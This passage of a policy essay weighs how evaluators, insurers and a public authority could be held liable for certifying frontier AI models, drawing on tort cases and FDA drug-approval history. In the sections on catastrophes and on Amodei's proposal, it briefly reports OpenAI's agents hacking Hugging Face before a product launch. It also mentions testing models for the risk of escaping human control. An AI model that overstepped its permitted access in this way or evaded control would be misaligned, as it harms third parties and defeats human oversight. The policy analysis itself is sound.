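Unless a legislature adopts strict liability, most victims will have to prove negligence, including that the evaluator owed them a duty of care. The leading American case on certifiers began with a 1924 audit of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer. The accountants, Touche, Niven & Co., certified a balance sheet that put the company's net worth at about $1.07 million, when it was actually insolvent. An employee had added more than $700,000 of fictitious sales to the ledger, and nobody at the accounting firm checked them against the invoices, which lacked shipping numbers and customers' order numbers.

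The accountants supplied 32 signed copies without asking who would see them. Stern showed one to Ultramares, a finance company, which lent him money and lost much of it. A jury awarded Ultramares about $187,000 for negligence. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, agreed that the jury could find the audit careless but threw out the award. He feared that one blunder would make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He held that accountants owed a duty of care to their client but only a duty of honesty to strangers.

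Accountants still had a substantial duty to be honest, because Cardozo treated claiming knowledge they didn't have as fraud. The court granted Ultramares a new trial on that ground. By the same reasoning, an evaluator that certified that a model had passed a test, without running the test, could be liable for fraud even if it sincerely believed the model would pass.

Cardozo also had to explain an earlier case, *Glanzer v. Shepard*, in which public weighers had issued a false certificate for a load of beans. The seller ordered the certificate, but the weighers gave the buyer a copy and knew he would pay according to the weight it stated. They owed the buyer a duty of care because informing him was the whole purpose of the job. If a developer hired an evaluator specifically to reassure one large customer, the evaluator would be in much the same position.

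Section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, turns this distinction into a rule. A professional who carelessly supplies false information for use in business is liable for the financial losses of people who justifiably relied on it, but only if they belong to a limited group that the professional meant to inform, or knew the client meant to inform. A bank that bought access to a model after the developer sent it the evaluator's report might qualify. An investor who found the report online probably would not. If the professional has a public duty to provide the information, however, liability extends to everyone the duty is meant to protect. A statute that required evaluators to inform the public could therefore expose them to many more claims, unless it also gave them immunity.

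Physical harm is different. Cardozo acknowledged that a careless manufacturer could owe a duty to people its product injured, even if they had never dealt with it, but he was reluctant to treat careless words like a defective car. Section 324A of the Restatement partly bridges this gap. It covers anyone who performs a service for another person and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect third parties. If the service is careless and a third party suffers physical harm, the provider is liable if at least one of these is true:

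- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The provider had taken on a duty that its client owed to the third party.
- The harm happened because the client or the third party relied on the service.

In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a consumer sue a certifier for negligent misrepresentation. She had slipped on a vinyl floor in new shoes, which she had bought partly because they carried *Good Housekeeping*'s seal of approval. The magazine's publisher had presented itself as an independent judge of the shoes and profited from the seal. But the court refused to make the publisher strictly liable, partly because a good design could still produce a defective pair, and the publisher had not endorsed each pair individually. This reason is weaker for AI, since copies of a model are identical. However, the developer can change the filters and software around the model,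 so people may end up using a different system from the one the evaluator certified.

### Could an injured bystander sue?

Suppose an evaluator tests a model's safeguards carelessly and reports that they prevent criminals from using it for serious cyberattacks. Criminals get past the safeguards and use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient dies because doctors can't see her records, and her family sues the evaluator.

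The family can't rely much on *Hanberry*, because the patient bought nothing and never saw a seal. Section 552 doesn't help either, since it covers only financial loss. Section 324A is more promising because the developer's reliance on the evaluation would be enough, even if the patient had never heard of the evaluator.

Proving carelessness might not be the hardest part for the family, even if every evaluator used the same poor test. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts ask what was reasonable, which can be more than what is customary. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat unfit because it had no working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one. A radio would have cost little compared with the lost cargo. A court could reason similarly about a cheap test that evaluators usually skip.

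The evaluator's best defence is that its work made no difference. It would argue that a careless inspector who misses an existing danger doesn't increase the risk, and courts have often agreed. It would also deny that it took on the developer's duty to test the model, because the developer ran its own tests. OpenAI's description of outside evaluators as an additional layer of validation would support that denial, since courts tend to distinguish between replacing someone's precautions and adding to them.

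The family would still have to prove reliance, with evidence that the developer cancelled one of its own tests because of the evaluation, or would have delayed the release if the report had been worse. They would need much the same evidence to prove causation. Reliance is the weakest part of the claim, because today's evaluators have no power to stop a release and the developer's reasons for going ahead are mostly in its own files.

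The evaluator could also blame the criminals, but this defence is less persuasive when the safeguards were meant to stop that kind of crime. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm caused by others, and think AI companies should be responsible for misuse in the same way. Holding evaluators responsible too would go a step further, since they don't run the safeguards.

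A certifier would be easier to sue if developers needed its favourable opinion before they could release a model, because the family could easily show that the approval mattered. This is presumably one reason why licensed evaluators want immunity. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who work in good faith and follow established best practice, while avoiding a gap in liability. This compromise would not help the family if the best practice was inadequate.

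The developer could sue the evaluator under their contract, but it may also have trouble winning. Under the doctrine of *in pari delicto*, courts sometimes refuse to help a plaintiff who shares the blame for the wrong. Eckstein and Shapira, in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, want courts to reconsider how they apply this doctrine, because it blocks companies from suing their outside advisers for negligence and breach of contract. A developer that had hidden a dangerous result from its evaluator would deserve little sympathy. But if neither the developer nor the victims can sue successfully, the evaluator has little reason to fear a lawsuit.

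### When the evaluator can't pay

Even if the people harmed were sure to win in court, an evaluator might not have enough reason to be careful. Suppose an evaluator has $20 million in assets and a 1% chance of wrongly approving a model, which would cause $1 billion of harm. Another round of testing would cost $1 million and reduce the chance to 0.5%.

The test reduces the expected harm from $10 million to $5 million, so society should want it. But the evaluator can't lose more than its $20 million. If it is strictly liable, the test reduces its expected damages from $0.2 million to $0.1 million, so it would be spending $1 million to save $0.1 million. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. Raising the damages to $10 billion wouldn't change its decision.

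A negligence rule gives the evaluator slightly more reason to run the test. If courts would consider it careless to skip the test, running it removes all of the evaluator's liability and saves it $0.2 million. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, reports a general version of this argument by the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who found that people with limited assets can have more reason to be careful under negligence than under strict liability. In this example, the saving is still far too small to persuade the evaluator to run the test. Victims who had to prove that the test would probably have prevented their disaster would also narrowly fail, because it would have prevented only half of the disasters.

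| Who decides whether to test | Most it can lose | What the test saves it | Is it worth $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $1 billion | $5 million | Yes |
| Evaluator, strict liability | $20 million | $0.1 million | No |
| Evaluator, negligence | $20 million | Up to $0.2 million | No |
| Insurer that covers half the harm | $500 million | $2.5 million | Yes |

An insurer with $500 million at stake would pay for the test. Under strict liability, anyone with more than $200 million at stake would pay for it too. That includes the largest developers, which could pay the whole $1 billion and would save up to $5 million by testing. So for harm of this size, holding developers liable might be enough, as long as their managers take the risk of a lawsuit seriously. Insurance helps more when the developer is smaller or the harm is larger.

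The insurer saves $2.5 million only if victims always win compensation. An insurer pays when a court holds its client liable or the client settles, and people can be hurt without either happening. If victims could recover in only one disaster out of three, the test would save the insurer about $0.8 million, and the insurer would not buy it. When victims sue developers, they still face the problems of proof that protect evaluators, though these may be less severe.

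### Weil's proposal to make insurers the verifiers

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance and having insurers do the job that others would give to IVOs. The government would set the minimum coverage. An insurer would examine the developer with its own specialists or hire an evaluation firm to do so. It would base the premium on what it could observe before any loss, such as training compute, safety test results and how widely the developer deploys its models. It would charge more when the evidence was unclear, so developers could save money by becoming easier to inspect.

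The policy would cover the developer's operations as a whole, usually for a year. A new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's weights, or an unexpected capability would trigger another assessment. The insurer could make continued coverage depend on fixing a safety problem. The developer would get no immunity. Weil thinks Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to add the requirement.

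The evaluator might run the same tests as an IVO, but would answer to a company that loses money if the tests are wrong. Weil argues that an insurer that is too lenient will pay more in claims, while one that is too strict will lose clients. In 2002, Joshua Ronen made a related proposal that insurers cover losses from companies' misleading financial statements.

Weil's argument works best when claims are frequent. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer that charges far too little has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. The insurer has more to lose than an ordinary auditor, but its managers may not, because they could collect bonuses for a decade and retire before a disaster happens. Developers would also choose their insurers, so they could still look for the one that asked the fewest questions.

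Weil thinks that the government could oversee this without AI expertise, because it would only have to set the minimum coverage and check that insurers were solvent. This seems too optimistic, because a regulator can't tell whether an insurer has enough capital without some idea of how large the losses could be and whether several clients could suffer them at once. A flaw in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims on the same day. The regulator would still need some AI expertise, though less than one that judged every safety test.

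### The lesson of Underwriters Laboratories

Weil argues that the history of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which advocates of licensing often cite, supports insurance instead. UL, whose mark appears on billions of electrical and other products, began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers who would lose money if dangerous wiring burned buildings down. It earned its authority while it answered to those insurers. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, but Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could injure. Frontier AI often endangers people who aren't customers.

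Partnoy, who dates UL's founding to 1901, agrees that it earned its early reputation honestly. By the early 1920s, consumers relied heavily on its labels. But he attributes its later dominance partly to the government. When he searched the federal regulations in 2001, he found more than a hundred provisions that mentioned UL, which meant many manufacturers needed its approval whatever they thought of its tests. If he is right, UL's later dominance isn't good evidence that private certification or insurance works.

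The early history does support Weil, but fire insurance differs from liability insurance. A fire insurer pays the owner of a burned building without anyone having to prove that the maker of the wiring was careless, so it has a reason to prevent nearly every fire. An AI developer's liability insurer would pay only if the developer was liable, and could save money by helping the developer fight victims in court. Companies that insure hospitals against cyberattacks might be closer to the old fire insurers. They would pay however the attack happened, but they have no contract with the developer and can't demand to inspect its models.

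Liability insurers might even prefer not to know some things. According to Kraakman, employers who are strictly liable for their employees' wrongs may avoid investigating if what they find could be used against them. An insurer that discovered a serious flaw would have good reason to get it fixed, but also to keep the discovery out of writing, because a written record would give future victims evidence. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, which would help if they still made candid ones.

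### Catastrophes that nobody can insure

Weil accepts that insurance can't cover the worst outcomes. He notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and that an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. No insurer could pay that, so insurers would be judgment-proof too. Premiums would reflect only the losses insurers could pay, and insurers would have no more reason than a paid auditor to worry about the rest.

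One of his remedies is to make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. This should deter an insurer from inventing a test result or hiding a warning. But it would be hard to show that an honest estimate was false. If an insurer puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand, neither a catastrophe nor a decade without one proves the estimate wrong. The insurer would also be paying out of the same limited assets.

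Another remedy is to make all frontier developers pay a share when one of them causes a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. This would make more money available to pay each court judgment and give developers a reason to care about their rivals' safety. The government could also share extreme losses, as it does under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which caps total payouts at $100 billion a year. A government guarantee would help victims, but a free one would leave developers less reason to avoid the largest losses.

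The most useful remedy may be punitive damages for near misses. If a developer's carelessness did little harm but had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, a court could order the developer to pay something like $1 billion, which it could afford, rather than $100 billion, which it never could. But somebody must estimate the 1%, and the two sides' experts would probably give a jury wildly different figures.

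Weil also argues that precautions that prevent insurable losses often prevent catastrophes too. His example is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, where the same failures of safeguards and containment could have led to something far worse. The argument is plausible for security and containment but less convincing for biological weapons, because a model that could help someone start a pandemic might not cause smaller losses that would lead an insurer to demand better filters.

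### Pricing, capacity and the market in 2026

Weil argues, contrary to sceptics, that insurers can price a risk with almost no history of losses, because they don't need to know its exact probability, only a price at which they are willing to take it. Insurers covered satellite launches before there were any records of losses, and sold cyber insurance while they were still collecting data.

He also cites nuclear power, where insurers formed pools in 1957 to cover reactors that had never melted down. But that example also supports the sceptics. Kierans and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson Act, passed that year, capped liability for a nuclear accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Insurers therefore covered only part of the risk, and victims could not claim for losses above the cap.

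AI insurance could run into the same limit. Weil says a developer that can't afford the premium for a dangerous practice should stop, and that this would be the system working as intended. That is fair if the premium is high because the practice is dangerous. But insurers might refuse to sell enough coverage at any price because they don't understand the risk or don't have the capital. A high minimum coverage requirement would then ban frontier development even for safe developers, while a low one would leave the insurer with too little at stake to test carefully.

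Insurers already sell several kinds of AI coverage, according to Weil's account of the market in July 2026. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbots' errors and invented facts. Some cyber insurers have extended their policies to security failures caused by AI and to fraud with deepfakes. AI companies have also started buying coverage for agents and helping to develop safety standards linked to insurance.

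These products give insurers some experience with AI, but they are far from covering a frontier developer for a billion dollars of harm to strangers. Weil doesn't expect the market to cover the largest catastrophes by itself, because a developer gains little by insuring against damages it could never pay anyway, so he wants to make insurance compulsory.

Some insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues urged governments to decide on these requests quickly and recommended that they buy frontier AI only from companies with explicit coverage for AI-related risks. This purchasing rule would be a much smaller step than Weil's proposal, and legislatures could learn from it how much risk insurers will take, and at what price, before having to set a minimum for everyone.

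## The case for approval by a public authority, and the record of drug regulation

Licensed evaluators and insurers earn their money from developers, who can usually take their business elsewhere. A government agency that tested models itself would have no client to lose. A statute could also empower it to demand a developer's full files and punish a developer that withheld them. METR and the existing government institutes rely on developers' consent for this access.

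The best argument for public approval is that whoever decides how much risk is acceptable should answer to the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private IVO would make that decision for people who had no say in hiring it. If an agency made it, voters could at least punish the politicians who appointed the agency's leaders.

Governments already do some kinds of safety testing themselves and leave others to private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing where risks were severe or poorly understood, where checking was expensive, and where the auditor had to see sensitive information. Private parties did more where there was a lot to check and the risks were lower. American officials, for example, can't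 examine every radio device on sale, and a faulty one rarely does much harm.

By this reasoning, public bodies or experts they appoint should run the most sensitive tests of frontier models, such as those that need access to a model's internal workings or could reveal how to build a weapon. Private auditors could check a developer's governance, most of its security and its scores on standard benchmarks, under public supervision. Stein and colleagues also found that officials in several industries first examined the evidence themselves, then wrote guidelines based on what they learned, and later let private auditors take over. The FRONTIER Act would roughly reverse this order by starting with private evaluators while hardly any standards exist.

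The comparison describes how governments have divided the work but doesn't measure whether any of the nine regimes kept people safe. Slow hiring is also an obvious weakness of public bodies. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of people to audit advanced AI, with up to a dozen collecting evidence on a single threat. They call this a rough first estimate. It is probably too low now, because they scaled it to an American industry worth $25 billion in 2024.

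### Amodei's proposal

The best-known plan for giving a government this power comes from Amodei, the head of a frontier developer. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and proposes regulating them roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Outsiders would test each model for its risk of enabling cyberattacks or biological weapons, escaping human control, or automating research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could then block the model's release or reverse it.

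The testers in Amodei's plan could be government staff or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, so the plan is compatible with licensing. It differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in how much the government could do with the test results. OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in that proposal can't block deployment.

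Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November, with five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes them at length:

- A developer would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or deploying one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block releases, training and internal use.
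- Embedded evaluators would get "roughly employee-like access" to a developer's safety practices.
- A much more capable model would have to wait before helping to build its successors.
- Legislation would moderate how quickly AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block training and internal use matters a great deal because an AI model can cause harm outside the company before it is released, whereas a drug is harmless to the public while it is still in the laboratory. OpenAI's agents, for example, hacked Hugging Face before a product launch.

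Amodei's test for blocking a model, an "unacceptable risk to the public", is much broader than the imminent catastrophic risk that the FRONTIER Act requires. Still, the veto he describes is weaker than a requirement for approval before release, because it lets a developer go ahead when officials are overworked or undecided. Mandatory testing would narrow this difference if developers had to finish the tests before release.

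Amodei would also keep lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and endorses a passage in which he writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. The passage is about developers, so it leaves open whether a private tester should be liable for a wrong result.

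Senate negotiators have been working on a similar power. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft that Reuters described in September would also give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Because a public authority answers to voters, those who elect a government that dislikes regulation will get either a safety authority that also dislikes it or none.

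### The charge of regulatory capture

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". Sacks argues that audits and embedded evaluators are fixed costs that a developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can easily afford, but a startup may not. The rules would therefore protect the largest companies from competition, whatever their effect on safety.

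In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. A few firms each have a lot to gain from a favourable rule, so they follow the issue and lobby, while the loss is spread so thinly across millions of consumers that most don't notice. Stigler thought protection from new competitors was one of the favours industries wanted most.

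People now use "capture" for a second problem, in which the agency is too lenient with the firms it is supposed to control. The two problems can need opposite remedies, because rules that keep competitors out may be too strict, or at least too expensive, while an agency that passes dangerous products needs to be stricter.

Sacks complained that the plan could not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Anthropic's June proposal would have covered only models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to Quartz (2026). That is a tenth of the threshold in several US laws, but most small custom models would still fall far below it. The objection is stronger for a new company training a frontier model, because it would face the full cost before it had much revenue. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones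 that people can download and strip of their safeguards, so exempting them carries risk.

It is fair to suspect Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted after the September essay that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has the most to gain from a rule that makes everyone slow down. That is a reason to keep Anthropic from drafting the rule, but it has little bearing on whether a public authority would be a good idea. If anything, Karpf's worry about companies regulating themselves supports having one.

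A government that can block a model can also use that power for political ends, by threatening a company whose chief executive has criticised the president or favouring one whose chief executive has not. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework it released with the June essay, warns against overly broad power. Published criteria and a right to appeal would help, but they would also slow the authority down.

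### How the FDA approves a drug

Since 1938, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had to review new drugs before companies can sell them, so it has had time to succeed and fail in most of the ways an AI authority might.

A company starts with laboratory and animal tests, then sends the FDA its plan for human trials. Unless the agency objects within 30 days, the trials can begin. Phase 1 usually involves between 20 and 100 people and looks for a safe dose. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and gives a first idea of whether the drug works. In phase 3, researchers usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in about 300 to 3,000 patients. The company often agrees on the design of the phase 3 trials with the FDA beforehand, which makes it harder to change the standard for success later.

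The company then applies for approval and hands over its data, including records of individual patients. FDA doctors, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists check the analysis and often redo it. Inspectors may visit the factory and some of the hospitals that ran the trials. When a decision is difficult, the agency can ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the drug in public and vote, but it doesn't have to follow their advice. To approve the drug, the FDA must find "substantial evidence" that it works and conclude that its benefits outweigh its risks.

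FDA approval covers a specific product for specific uses, and the company needs further permission for important changes. The FDA rarely runs its own trials, so it depends on data from the applicant. But because selling a new drug without approval is illegal, a company that wants to sell one has to answer the FDA's questions, and no evaluator of frontier models has comparable power.

### What happens when an approval goes wrong

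The FDA got most of its powers after disasters. In 1937 a company sold a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required evidence of safety before sale. In the early 1960s, thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. Congress then required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

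The FDA had limited power over Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, after approving it in May 1999. The next year, a large trial found about four times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen might be protecting people's hearts. The FDA could not simply order Merck to change the label, and the two didn't agree on a new one until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo.

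Two months later, David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, told a Senate committee that Vioxx had caused heart attacks or sudden cardiac death in between 88,000 and 139,000 Americans. He blamed his own agency, saying it saw the companies it regulated as its clients. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits by patients and their families, but the FDA paid them nothing. That year, Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety studies and label changes after approving a drug.

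It isn't clear that the original approval was wrong, since the worst evidence came later. The clearer failure was that the FDA had few ways to act on that evidence short of taking the drug off the market. An AI authority could easily repeat this mistake if its statute gave it a strong veto at launch and little power afterwards.

The approval of Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, looks much more like a mistake. Biogen, its maker, stopped two phase 3 trials in March 2019 because they seemed likely to fail. It later reanalysed the data and found that patients on a high dose had declined slightly more slowly in one trial, but not in the other. In November 2020, the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the more favourable trial could serve as primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The agency's statisticians were also unconvinced.

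The FDA approved Aduhelm anyway in June 2021. It used accelerated approval, a faster route that required the company to show only that the drug removed a protein from the brain and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. The agency had told the advisers it wasn't planning to use that route. Three of them resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year.

In December 2022, after an 18-month investigation, two House committees reported that the FDA's process for approving Biogen's drug had been "rife with irregularities". FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges in a year, kept poor records of some of them, and wrote a joint briefing document for the FDA's advisers. Congress also tightened the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022, letting the FDA require a company to have a confirmatory trial under way before approval.

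Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, had already done more to limit the damage. In April 2022 it decided to cover Aduhelm only for patients in clinical trials, so hardly anyone bought it. The FDA never revoked its approval, but Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

The FDA has been held accountable through public investigations, angry resignations and new laws, most of which an evaluator working under a private contract could avoid. But these mostly led to better rules for later drugs, and patients who wanted compensation had to get it from the manufacturer.

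### Why victims can rarely sue the government

The US government can't be sued without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 allows suits over federal employees' negligence where a private person would be liable for the same conduct. The Act excludes claims based on a "discretionary function or duty", even if the official abused the discretion.

The leading case on certifiers arose from a fire in July 1973 on a Boeing 707 that belonged to the Brazilian airline Varig. The fire started in a lavatory and filled the cabin with thick smoke, and 124 of the 135 people on board died. Federal rules required waste bins that could contain a fire. The victims' families and the airline argued that regulators should not have certified the plane's design in 1958 with a bin that did not comply.

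A federal appeals court let the plaintiffs sue the government. It reasoned that a private inspector would be liable under section 324A of the Restatement, which covers carelessness in services needed to protect third parties, and that the government should be treated the same way. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984).

The record did not show that any official had ever looked at the bin. One manufacturer estimated that it would submit about 300,000 engineering drawings and changes to get a new wide-body aircraft certified, and the FAA had fewer than 400 engineers. The FAA therefore made manufacturers responsible for checking everything, relied partly on their staff, and did spot checks itself. It had a duty "to promote safety in air transportation, not to insure it". The court held that choosing this system was a policy decision about how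 to use limited resources, and that judges should not "second-guess" it through lawsuits. The exception also protected the staff who carried out the spot checks, because they had to decide how far to trust each manufacturer.

The court decided a second case at the same time. A small air taxi had crashed near Las Vegas in 1968 because of a badly installed cabin heater, killing all four people on board. The court rejected the claim in this case too, even though the trial judge had found that the installation broke FAA rules and that officials were negligent in certifying it.

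Four years later, in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court limited the exception. Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when he took an oral polio vaccine in 1979 and caught polio from it. The disease left him almost completely paralysed and unable to breathe without a respirator. His family settled with the manufacturer, then sued the government for licensing the vaccine and for releasing the batch. The Department of Justice argued that the exception barred claims that the FDA had licensed vaccines negligently.

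The court disagreed, again unanimously, and set out a two-step test. A judge first asks whether the official had any choice. If a statute, regulation or policy required a specific course of action, the official had no discretion to protect, and the exception doesn't apply. If the official did have a choice, the judge asks whether it was the kind that involves public policy. The government is immune only if it was.

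Regulators had to receive the manufacturer's test data, examine the vaccine, and determine that it met the safety standards before they issued a licence, so the family could sue if officials had skipped any of these steps. The family also alleged that the FDA had a firm policy of stopping every unsafe batch and that staff knowingly released this one. If that was true, they could sue over the batch as well.

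The court also considered the possibility that officials had followed every step but reached the wrong answer. The family said the standards were objective and scientific, while the government said applying them took a lot of policy judgment. One standard compared the vaccine's damage to monkeys' nervous systems with that of a reference vaccine. The court thought it knew too little about how officials applied the standards to decide, so it left the question to the trial judge.

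| Claim against the agency | Does the exception bar it? | Equivalent for an AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| It chose spot checks instead of full inspection | Yes (*Varig*) | It tests only a sample of the dangers a developer reports on |
| Staff missed an item while carrying out spot checks | Yes (*Varig*) | Staff don't test one route past the filters |
| It issued a licence without the required data | No (*Berkovitz*) | It approves a model before receiving a biological test that the law requires |
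| It never decided whether the product met the standard, or decided that it didn't, and approved it anyway | No (*Berkovitz*) | It signs an approval without the finding that the law requires |
| It wrongly decided that the product met the standard | It depends on whether the decision involved policy judgment | It wrongly decides that the safeguards are strong enough |

For a frontier model, the last kind of error is the most likely, and who could sue over it would depend largely on the wording of the statute. If Congress told the authority to block "unacceptable" risks, nearly every approval would involve policy judgment, and the authority would be nearly immune from suit. A rule against approving any model whose filters miss more than a certain share of attacks would leave much less room for this defence. But a law that specific could be out of date in months, and the authority might prefer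 vague rules because they would protect it from lawsuits.

Even after *Berkovitz*, certifying aircraft carries little legal risk for the government. In *Holbrook v. United States* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the exception still protected an FAA inspector's original certification of an aircraft. Even when victims do win, the money generally comes from the Treasury, with little effect on the official or the agency's budget. An injured person would probably find it harder to sue a public authority than a private evaluator with no special protection. For decades, public certifiers have had broadly the same immunity that looks excessive for IVOs in the FRONTIER Act.

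### Has the industry captured the FDA?

Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees in return for faster reviews. In the mid-2020s, these fees covered roughly two-thirds of the agency's spending on human drugs, and the fee for a full application was more than $4 million.

A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so a reviewer can't bring in more money by approving it. The industry's influence is less direct and comes through the renewal of the fees, which Congress must approve every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over what it will do in return, including how quickly it will review applications. The FDA currently aims to finish 90% of standard reviews of new drugs within ten months of accepting the application, and 90% of urgent reviews within six.

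If these deadlines lead reviewers to approve drugs before they finish checking them, approvals should cluster just before a deadline, and those drugs should have more safety problems later. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They examined when the FDA had approved new drugs since 1950, and compared the later safety records of drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with those of drugs approved at other times.

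After the 1992 act, approvals bunched up in the last weeks before the deadline. Drugs approved in those weeks had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the company for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. But few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the estimates were very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for withdrawals of 1.3 to 27.8.

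FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that they could not reproduce the result from the agency's own records. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, as well as signs that deadlines cut short discussion late in a review.

Part of this could have happened even if nobody rushed. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they might be approved close to the deadline and cause more problems later. That doesn't explain why the bunching began when the deadlines were introduced. There is good evidence that the deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions, but the evidence that they made those decisions worse is only suggestive.

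Neither finding shows that the FDA does whatever companies want. Leonard Sacks and other FDA scientists (2014) examined 302 applications for new drugs between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved only half of them on first submission and had still not approved about a quarter by the end of the study. An agency controlled by its industry would not turn down so many products on which companies had spent years and often hundreds of millions of dollars.

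Aduhelm fits the capture theory better, since officials worked closely with one company and then rejected the advice of almost everyone else they had asked. But patients' organisations also campaigned hard for approval, and people with a fatal disease and no good treatment have their own reasons to want a drug. The FDA may have been yielding to them as much as to Biogen. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), Carpenter argues that FDA officials work to protect the agency's reputation with several audiences, including doctors, scientists, patients and Congress. This explains both the agency's refusals and its occasional giving in to pressure better than Stigler's theory does.

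### Speed also saves lives

Before the fees, the FDA often took about two years to review a new drug, and afterwards it took roughly one. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that faster access had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It also estimated that drugs submitted under the new system, and later withdrawn by their makers for safety reasons, had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life. These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much good each drug did, but the estimate of the benefits would have to be far too high for the harm to have outweighed them.

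The best reply to critics of industry funding is that a slow review is also a kind of wrong decision, though its victims are hard to identify. The families of people killed by a bad drug can testify before Congress, but when a good drug arrives a year late, hardly anyone blames the FDA for the deaths the drug would have prevented. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law passed after thalidomide had more than halved the number of new drugs and done patients more harm than good. AIDS activists, who had good reason to be angry, surrounded the FDA's headquarters in 1988 to demand faster access to experimental drugs.

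The same bias could affect an AI authority. Suppose a model would be worth $100 million a week to the public but has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $50 billion of damage. Four more weeks of testing would find the flaw, if it exists, half of the time. Waiting costs $400 million and prevents $250 million of expected damage, so the authority should approve the model now. An official who would be blamed for the disaster but not for the delay would wait. If the flaw would instead cause $200 billion of damage, waiting prevents $1 billion of expected damage, and the official would be right to wait.

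Those figures are invented, but they show why excessive caution is less worrying when the possible harm is enormous. Amodei makes a similar distinction. He wants stricter control of frontier models, but worries that the FDA and its European counterpart will be too slow for medicines that AI helps discover. He says they typically take seven or eight years to see a drug through the regulatory process. The two aims can conflict, because blocking a model for six months may delay medicines it would have helped discover.

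### Judging models within weeks

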